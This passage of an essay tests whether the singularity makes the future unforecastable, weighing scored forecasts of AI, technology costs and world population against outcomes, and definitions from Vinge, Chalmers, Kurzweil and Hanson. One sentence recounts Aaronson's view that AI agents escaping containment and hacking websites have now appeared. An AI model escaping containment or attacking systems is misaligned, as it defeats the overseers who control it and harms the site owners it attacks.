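| Nuclear powers, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
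| Nuclear powers, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear powers, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts had a skill of about 0.5. On average, they gave a 72 percent chance to the events that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't. On borders, skill fell from about 0.3 at five years to 0.1 at 25, and the experts did no better than other well-informed people. Even so, the prediction horizon for both kinds of question was longer than 25 years.

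Tetlock and colleagues warn against making too much of this. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the period turned out to be calm. Only three countries on the nuclear list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' advantage rests on very few events. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they suspect that the questions were rather easy and the forecasters unusually good.

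Tetlock and colleagues' results on nuclear war show how people who earn a good record by expecting continuity may do worst when there is a sudden break with the past. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the other forecasters said 13 percent. No attack came, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had come, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

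Tests with other questions gave different results. Tetlock later ran the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament mostly about near-term world events. The online discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* quotes results in which ordinary participants did about as well as chance roughly a year before a question closed, although the best forecasters did much better. When the grantmaker Open Philanthropy scored 743 of its own predictions in 2022, it found no clear link between accuracy and how far ahead it was predicting, but its staff had chosen what to predict.

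### Forecasting costs without knowing the inventions

The studies so far tested people's forecasts, but Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a formula for forecasting the costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from various past dates, using only the data available by then, and compared them with what happened. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so an upward shock in one year permanently raises the path of future costs.

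This makes it possible to say in advance how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Suppose the yearly shocks are independent and have a standard deviation K, and the forecaster has estimated the trend from m earlier yearly changes. The standard deviation of the error after t years, measured on the logarithm of cost, is then:

error = K × √(t + t²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true trend. With K at 0.1 and 20 years of data, the error is 0.25 after five years and 0.63 after twenty. If the logarithm of cost has been falling by 0.1 a year, the central forecast for twenty years ahead is 14 percent of today's cost, with a likely range of about 7 to 25 percent. The forecaster is much less certain about year twenty than about year five, but can still be confident of a large fall.

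Farmer and Lafond found that trends sometimes break, but not often or severely enough to ruin the forecasts. Using a version of the model in which shocks can persist from one year to the next, they estimated only about a 5 percent chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They contrast this with expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

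Such forecasts are consistent with Popper's argument, because they give the combined effect of later discoveries without describing any of them. But the method requires an existing technology and a record of its costs, so nobody could have applied it to the steam engine before one was built. It also forecasts only prices, so someone who knew in 1970 exactly how cheap computing would be in 2010 would still have had to work out what people would do with it.

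### Why the record may mislead

We remember *The World Set Free* because Wells turned out to be right about the bomb, and few people now read the many forecasts from 1914 that proved wrong. Kott and Perconti mention a similar case. In 2014, journalists praised the accuracy of Isaac Asimov's 1964 description of life fifty years later, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored its predictions. Starting with a complete list, as Albright did, largely avoids this bias toward remembered successes within the list, but somebody still has to choose which list to grade. Even after a careful search, Mullins's team could not check 43 percent of the forecasts they had judged clear enough to assess, and those may have differed from the rest.

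Even when every forecast survives, vague wording makes some hard to score. Muehlhauser's examples include a prediction from 1964 that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. This could mean one vaccine against all of these diseases, which does not exist, or vaccines against many common ones, which do. Kott and Perconti threw out the vaguest statements and removed the qualifications from the others, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available." A cautious forecaster then gets full credit if X appears and none if it doesn't, and both scores are unfair because they ignore her qualification.

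Graders who know the outcome may unintentionally interpret such statements generously. A reader today will easily see the internet in a 1964 sentence about "a central data storage facility" with wide access, though a reader at the time might have imagined a large building full of magnetic tape. Mullins's team tried to limit this bias by keeping a standard dictionary of vague terms, but they revised it as they went along. A stricter method would have one group decide what each forecast means before another group looks up what happened.

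Kott and Perconti counted predicted technologies that failed to appear, but not technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them. They call this a profound limitation, and it is the most important omission for the unknowability criterion. Vinge worries that the things that matter most will be missing from our lists, and a high score on the items that are listed doesn't address that worry. For example, an expert on farming in 1700 could have correctly predicted twenty improvements to plows, seeds and drainage without ever thinking of the steam engine.

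## Is the course of AI becoming harder to forecast?

Vinge's 1993 forecast is now old enough to check. In *Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

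Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month the AI company OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. As of December 2026, his wider range still has four years left. Superintelligence has not arrived, but Vinge also counted close partnerships between people and machines. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, using the internal Claude models of his employer, the AI company Anthropic. On a generous reading of Vinge's forecast, this collaboration might qualify.

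His range can also be used to estimate the chance that the event happens in the years that remain. Suppose "surprised" meant a 5 percent chance that it would come before the range and a 5 percent chance that it would come after, with the other 90 percent spread evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, about 14 percentage points are left inside the range and 5 after it. Someone who had held this view since 1993 and learned nothing else since would then give a 73 percent chance of its happening by 2030. Several well-informed people said something similar in November 2026.

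Vinge dated the singularity by extending the steady improvement of computer hardware. He had no trend from which to predict what would set it off, and he guessed that the event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, he and other skeptical computer scientists expected plenty of warning. They said a superintelligence would not suddenly emerge from a hacker's basement, because people would first see AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, and then AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize problems. They considered these signs far-fetched, but Aaronson thinks they have now appeared.

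One forecast can't show whether the prediction horizon is shrinking. For that, we need forecasts of similar things from different years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers several times. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the third round, which 2,778 researchers answered in the fall of 2023. One question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, provided that nothing seriously disrupts science. These are the dates by which the combined answers gave an even chance:

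| Survey | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. This jump may not mean that researchers have become less able to forecast AI, because their answers about particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year.

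Answers to the broad question seem to depend rather heavily on how it is asked. Half the researchers were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half were asked for the chance by fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The forecast date was 2047 when the survey asked about machines doing every task, but 2116 when it asked about every occupation. The thirteen-year move is real, since it came from asking the same questions in the same ways, but it is much smaller than the 69-year gap between forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event.

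*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, leaves open whether the researchers' 2023 answer of 24 years was a response to evidence. The answer fits a pattern, since forecasters have long tended to place artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities, about 15 to 25 years in the future.

Experts have also been willing to predict what would happen after machines reached a high level of general ability. Those surveyed in 2012 and 2013 expected superintelligence to follow in less than thirty years (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Their estimate may have been far too long, but they evidently thought they could forecast beyond the arrival of such machines.

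A change in the average forecast doesn't show whether anyone was wrong, because forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. To measure foresight, we need forecasts whose target dates have passed.

### Scoring the forecasts of 2025

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

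Todd expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI solved 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent in September 2026. On a programming test, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53 percent a year early.

He traces his errors to two causes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which did last. Second, he misread low scores. If a model's score goes from 2 percent to 4 percent, a linear forecast puts the next score at 6 percent, but if scores are doubling, the next ones are 8, 16 and 32 percent. A forecaster who had extended the faster trend would have beaten most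 of the experts.

Progress also outpaced the panel's forecasts of how long a task AI can handle. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures this by how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the AI completes 80 percent of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, so most of the increase expected by the end of the year had appeared in less than three weeks.

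The forecasters correctly expected AI to improve on these tests, but it improved sooner than they thought. Most of them also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and so far it has.

Forecasts that are repeatedly too slow also don't show that AI is unpredictable, because anyone who knows about the error can correct for it, as they could with a clock that loses ten minutes a day. Todd offers a similar correction for the leaders of AI companies, who were mostly a little too optimistic: what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. But he worked this out after the results were in, and it doesn't fit every bold forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions,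 had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses included claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one hit was a prediction of a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

The ledger and Todd's comparison seem to point in opposite directions because they sample different people. Loud predictions get attention partly because they are extreme, and five is a very small sample. Together, the two sources suggest that from 2021 to 2026 the truth usually lay between the boldest public predictions and the odds that large panels gave when asked.

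*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that forecasters published in 2025, overestimated the pace of measurable AI progress and underestimated AI revenue. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. By July they had raised their estimate to 75 percent. Todd notes that the largest AI company in the scenario had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

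### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the hardest test for the view that AI remains predictable. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than the total for 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6 alone. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of them fully solve an open problem and another 27 percent solve special cases. The count includes 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rate as most important in mathematics.

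Forecasters had named this kind of event in advance and attached dates to it, so we can see how far off they were. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Here is what people had expected:

| Forecast made | Group | When AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | AI researchers | Even chance by about 2050 |
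| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | Median of about 2054 |
| 2025 | Experts on the institute's panel | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

Less than two years before the event, the researchers' predicted date was about 28 years too late. It had also moved later as the event approached, from roughly 2050 to 2054, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Todd had given the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

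The forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counted a solution reached with substantial help from AI as well as one by AI alone. The event has happened, so it counts as true for all three dates. The panel's Brier scores are 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040, where answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The experts did badly at short range and fairly well at long range because they thought AI would probably do this eventually but expected it later than it happened.

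Some experts were much closer than the median. The top quarter gave at least an even chance by 2030, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the same group gave 81 percent by 2040, compared with 30 percent for the bottom quarter. Todd also mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the wave, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy." Schmidt's forecast and Marcus's response show that people had considered the possibility and disagreed about it. One correct forecast doesn't prove that Schmidt has unusual foresight, since with enough people making predictions, someone was likely to be right.

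Mathematicians were also wrong about the kind of progress they were watching, not just its timing. Several AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 math Olympiad, and few people had expected them to become so good so quickly. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that Olympiad problems have known answers, so success at them might not carry over to research. Todd too had expected a larger gap between solving hard exercises and having new ideas. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt was still using the Olympiad gold medal as a baseline for what AI could do.

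djbinder found no support for another natural guess, that AI would mostly find counterexamples because a computer can search through many cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by humans over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar share, 21 percent, for OpenAI's 372 results.

These mistakes matter more for Vinge's case than the late dates do, because the forecasters had misjudged which abilities go together. Even so, their failure was much less severe than the goldfish's. Mathematicians could immediately understand what had happened, and often recognized their own methods in the proofs. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two entirely different problems. Tim Santens, also quoted there, had considered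 one of the results "complete science fiction," but he could at least imagine it.

Mathematicians have nevertheless become less confident in their predictions about the near future. Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, describes how the general view shifted in about half a year from "AI can't do research level mathematics" to acceptance that it can solve many research problems, including some long-standing ones. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reported only that mathematical discovery was probably speeding up but was hard to measure. In September, Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, wrote that none of us can predict where we will be in two years, or even in three months.

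Auffinger is right if he means that it is hard to predict which theorems will be proved or how mathematicians will spend their days. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a rate of 9 percent, and it would have been very hard to predict which problems would yield them. But someone who knew that rate could have made a sensible guess at how many of the next thousand comparable problems the same model would solve.

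### A surprise for the optimists

People who expected fast progress had forecast 2026 fairly well until November, when they were surprised too. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on November 5. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the combined test score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year after that. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed.

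*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, combines these estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

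A forecaster should expect a 4 percent event now and then, and this one depends on uncertain numbers. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and a speed-up of 1.1 times would hardly need explaining. The 80 percent figure is an acknowledged guess. METR's view is that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it removed the evidence for this from the public report.

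Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts in response to the estimate. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. He and his colleagues use the term to mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They estimated the date in several ways, such as extrapolating the recent rate of progress or the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

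Lifland and colleagues kept their model after it failed. They threw out the simulated histories that didn't match METR's estimate, took a new date from the rest, and then looked for the faulty part of the model. Forecasters normally deal with a surprise this way. They would have to discard their models, as Vinge expected, only if surprises came so often that no repair lasted.

If METR's main estimate is right, however, it suggests one way the forecasting horizon could have shrunk. Suppose forecasters can foresee what AI will be able to do for about the next 30 points of progress, and little after that. They could see two years ahead when AI was improving by 15 points a year, but only about one year ahead at 29 points a year. Nobody knows whether foresight works like this, but it would explain why people who follow AI closely feel they can't see as far ahead as before, even when they can still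 extend the curve.

### What does disagreement tell us?

In November 2026, prominent people made very different forecasts about AI. Digg reported on November 25 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent. Two days later, in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Patel had revised his own forecast two weeks earlier in the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a major reason he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

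Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Legg's minimal AGI is roughly a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do, while full automation requires machines to take over every job, including the physical ones. Someone could consistently agree with both Legg and Erdil. The panel's median forecast of 2050 for AGI isn't directly comparable with either, because it uses a demanding definition and is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Without that condition, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving moves to somewhere in the late 2050s.

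People can also misreport what a survey figure measures when they repeat it. Wladawsky-Berger's summary reports that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey question asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match for actual AI progress. The institute corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out the difference.

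Forecasters who had seen the same public evidence still disagreed substantially about similar events. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that disagreement of this sort started Tetlock on his career. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts held quite different views of how the cold war was going, which made it hard to say what an expert was. If one analyst gives an event a 90 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent, one of them will score 0.81. Wide disagreement therefore shows that some of the experts lack skill on that question. But the other analyst may be very good, and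 we may be unable to tell in advance which is which. For someone who has to act on the forecasts, that is nearly as bad as having no good forecaster, but it is a different problem, which a record of past scores can solve.

In the panel's 2025 report, about half of the variation in forecasts came from the uncertainty of individual experts and about half from differences between them. About half would therefore remain even if all the experts agreed on their central guesses.

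Agreement among forecasters does not guarantee that an event is predictable either. In 2025, experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers to the Millennium Prize question. They gave the event a 10 percent chance of happening by 2027, and it happened in 2026. A rise or fall in disagreement is therefore weak evidence about the prediction horizon.

### Has the singularity begun?

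Two leaders of AI companies have said that the course of AI has become harder to forecast, and both used Vinge's image. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then made dated forecasts, which would be impossible past an event horizon in the thesis's sense. He wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He also predicted that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

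The first of these predictions can now be checked, and after the mathematical results of 2026 it is hard to deny that Altman was right. His forecast was more accurate than the expert panel's median, and he made it from a position he described as past the horizon. He defines the singularity by growth. He writes that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but that it is "one smooth curve." Forecasters can extend a smooth curve, and it has no point at which forecasting has to stop.

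Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" at the meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on October 17, 2026 (printed in *Import AI 477*; Clark 2026). He says researchers and novelists have long forecast a future, which they call the singularity, in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He says it began in 2026. Clark, too, defines the singularity by acceleration, and adds a remark about human understanding. He then quotes Vinge's line about the point where our models must be discarded.

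Immediately afterwards, he tells his audience of economists and bankers that science as a whole will speed up, and that what has happened to software will happen to science and robotics. He says new general-purpose technologies, like those that created industries around the internet and the phone, may come along more often. He argues by analogy with software, a field he knows well, since Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. This is an ordinary way to forecast, and it depends on having a model that still works.

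Clark could fairly reply that he is discarding one model and keeping another. For half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while each researcher seemed to achieve less, and economists have come to expect inventions to get harder to find. Clark expects that trend to reverse. But in that case, "our models must be discarded" means only that one important trend will end. That has happened before, and forecasters can sometimes predict it.

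Both men run companies that sell the technology, so they benefit if it seems momentous. That is a reason to check their claims, and we can do so using their own definition. If the singularity is an acceleration, METR's estimate and djbinder's count are evidence that something like it has started, at least in AI research and mathematics. Under the unknowability criterion, their claims would instead require evidence that the best forecasters can no longer foresee what follows, and Altman's forecast for 2026 would count against that.

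### What would show a shrinking horizon?

Testing this would require asking forecasters similar questions about AI every year, at several lead times, and scoring their answers against a reference forecast chosen beforehand. For tests of AI's abilities, a good reference might be a continuation of the recent trend, because "no change" is too easy to beat. If forecasters in 2025 could beat the trend up to three years ahead, but forecasters in 2028 could beat it only up to one year ahead, the forecast horizon would have shrunk. If the later group's dates were all too late by the same factor, however, correcting for that factor would restore their skill.

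No such series exists yet. The institute's panel comes closest, but it started in the summer of 2025, so its first two-year forecasts come due in 2027. The AI Impacts surveys go back to 2016, but the second round came six years after the first. We have good evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and 2026, but much less evidence that they did better in 2015, when hardly anyone scored their forecasts.

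Forecasting in general shows no sign of breaking down. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, which found that events usually happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though with a consistent bias in some high-stakes areas. The study tested calibration, which a forecaster can achieve by quoting base rates, so it provides little evidence of how far ahead anyone could see.

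The best available forecasts may soon come from machines. In a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), GPT-4 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, had a better score of 0.101. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters trailed a team of human professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If this continues, the prediction horizon for AI could lengthen while people's unaided foresight gets worse, and a survey of human experts would show only the second change.

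## Which definitions of a singularity do without unpredictability?

When Altman and Clark said that a singularity had begun, they borrowed Vinge's image of a horizon but meant an acceleration. Most alternatives to the unknowability criterion also define a singularity by something that happens in the world: machines design better machines, technology or the economy speeds up, or AI changes human life as much as farming did. Forecasters could predict any of these events, and in one case have named the day, without making it less of a singularity.

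### The singularity of November 13, 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. A larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and cooperate to keep each other alive, whereas biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because animals compete for food.

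Von Foerster and colleagues let the growth rate rise almost in proportion to the population, which produces hyperbolic growth. They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The estimates typically lay within about 7 percent of the curve. The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, plus or minus five and a half years. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, because November 13 was von Foerster's birthday.

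The date also became easier to predict as it approached. According to the 1960 calculation, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Vinge's opaque wall, by contrast, is supposed to make forecasting harder as it gets closer.

The following table compares the formula with later United Nations estimates, in billions of people:

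| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Writers give different dates for the break. Sandberg and others put it around 1970, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* even found the population above the formula's prediction in 1994. These dates are compatible because the first describes the population's growth rate and the later ones describe its total. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk 2026) points out that the growth rate peaked in the 1960s, whereas the formula required it to keep rising, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000. But the population was above the curve when its growth began to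 slow, so it did not fall below the curve until the 1990s, about twenty years after the growth rate had departed from the formula.

November 13, 2026 passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The margin of error on that date lasts until the spring of 2032, but we can test the formula now. If we move the date to the end of that margin and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, it gives a current population of about 33 billion.

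Cohen says von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula doesn't, but the 1960 article ends by calling for a lower birth rate. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that later generations would not starve but would be "squeezed to death" unless society developed a "peoplo-stat," a way of holding the population steady. They estimated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. According to Shendruk, the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, although no central authority brought this about. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that it is hopeless to extrapolate from a fixed model of a system that can regulate itself.

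No population can be infinite, so an equation with a mathematical singularity like this one must fail by the exact date of that singularity. We can't tell from the equation whether famine, crowding or smaller families will make it fail, or how early. Sandberg quotes a suggestion by Johansen and Sornette that such singularities foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. World population did change regime, but gradually, and more than fifty years before that date.

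Although this equation failed, population could still be forecast. The 1980 report overestimated the population of 2000 by only about 4 percent, while von Foerster's formula overestimated it by about 13 percent. The later forecasters had the advantage of twenty more years of data, but they succeeded because they did not assume that the growth rate would keep rising.

### Machines that design better machines

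The philosopher David Chalmers builds his definition on Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three uses of the word. In a loose sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense, which he considers the core one: a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. His argument that this will happen has three premises:

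1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence.

By superintelligence, he means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He expects the first step within centuries and each later step within decades, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. He doesn't count everything that would prevent a singularity as such an obstacle, because his conclusion would then be the almost trivial claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

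Neither the definition nor the premises mention foresight, and the conclusion is itself a forecast. If Vinge is right about greater minds, an intelligence explosion will make the future unpredictable, but we would have to argue for that separately.

To observe an intelligence explosion, we would need to see both that machines were becoming much more capable and that they were causing their own improvement. METR's estimates for Anthropic cover both, giving a rate of progress and a guess at how much of the recent speed-up is due to AI. But a speed-up could be the start of an explosion or of a feedback loop that soon dies out. The computer scientist Toby Walsh expects something like the latter. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) points out that a system can keep improving itself forever without becoming much more capable. If it gains 50 percent of its original ability, then 25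 percent, then 12.5 percent and so on, its ability will never double.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers a similar objection by noting that his argument requires every generation to improve by at least some fixed amount. This requirement makes the argument valid, but it doesn't show that real machines will meet it. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. If his objection and his forecast are both right, machines will surpass us without a singularity in Chalmers's sense.

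Another difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed scale. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Daniel Dennett objects that any scale people devise will be biased toward human abilities. Chalmers replies that such a scale would at least measure something we care about. That seems enough to make a rise to superintelligence important, but not enough to establish whether the rise is speeding up.

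Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, tries to avoid the problem with a "strong" definition, under which machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time and so exceeds any threshold we choose. In his illustration, human intelligence is 100 times that of computers at the start, but computers improve by 59 percent a year and catch up in about ten years. Machines then do the engineering, so their growth rate rises in proportion to their intelligence, which becomes infinite about 2.2 years later. If human intelligence were 1,000 times theirs at the start, that would delay the date by only about five years.

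Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits would stop the growth before it became infinite, so no real event could meet the strong definition. He also expects the change to make further forecasts impossible, but the equations don't imply this. Like the equations for world population, they give a date by which they must have stopped working, and we need other reasons for any belief about what comes next.

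### Accelerating change

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He dates it to 2045 and expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

Kurzweil bases this on his "law of accelerating returns". In Sandberg's summary, each stage of progress provides better tools for the next, which makes progress exponential. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more useful, so the exponential rate rises. Any one method eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

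Kendiukhov writes this kind of growth as e^(e^(c + kt)), where t is time and c and k are constants. The curve becomes extremely steep, but it has a finite value at every date. No point on it stands out as the singularity, so we have to pick a level, as Kurzweil did with a billion times human intelligence. A lower level, such as a thousand times, would give an earlier year on the same curve.

One could check Kurzweil's prediction by tracking the cost and performance of technologies over decades and asking whether life had changed irreversibly. The tracking is fairly easy once someone has chosen the technologies, but deciding whether life has changed enough requires judgment because the definition doesn't specify a threshold.

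Kurzweil's method depends on trends remaining predictable all the way to the singularity. He also compares the singularity to an event horizon, but argues that we can reason about life beyond it, much as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole without having been inside one.

### A jump in economic growth

Economic output is easier to measure than intelligence or technological change. In a paper from 2000, "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes," Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of roughly steady growth. The last row of this table shows what would happen if growth sped up once more by a similar factor:

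| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

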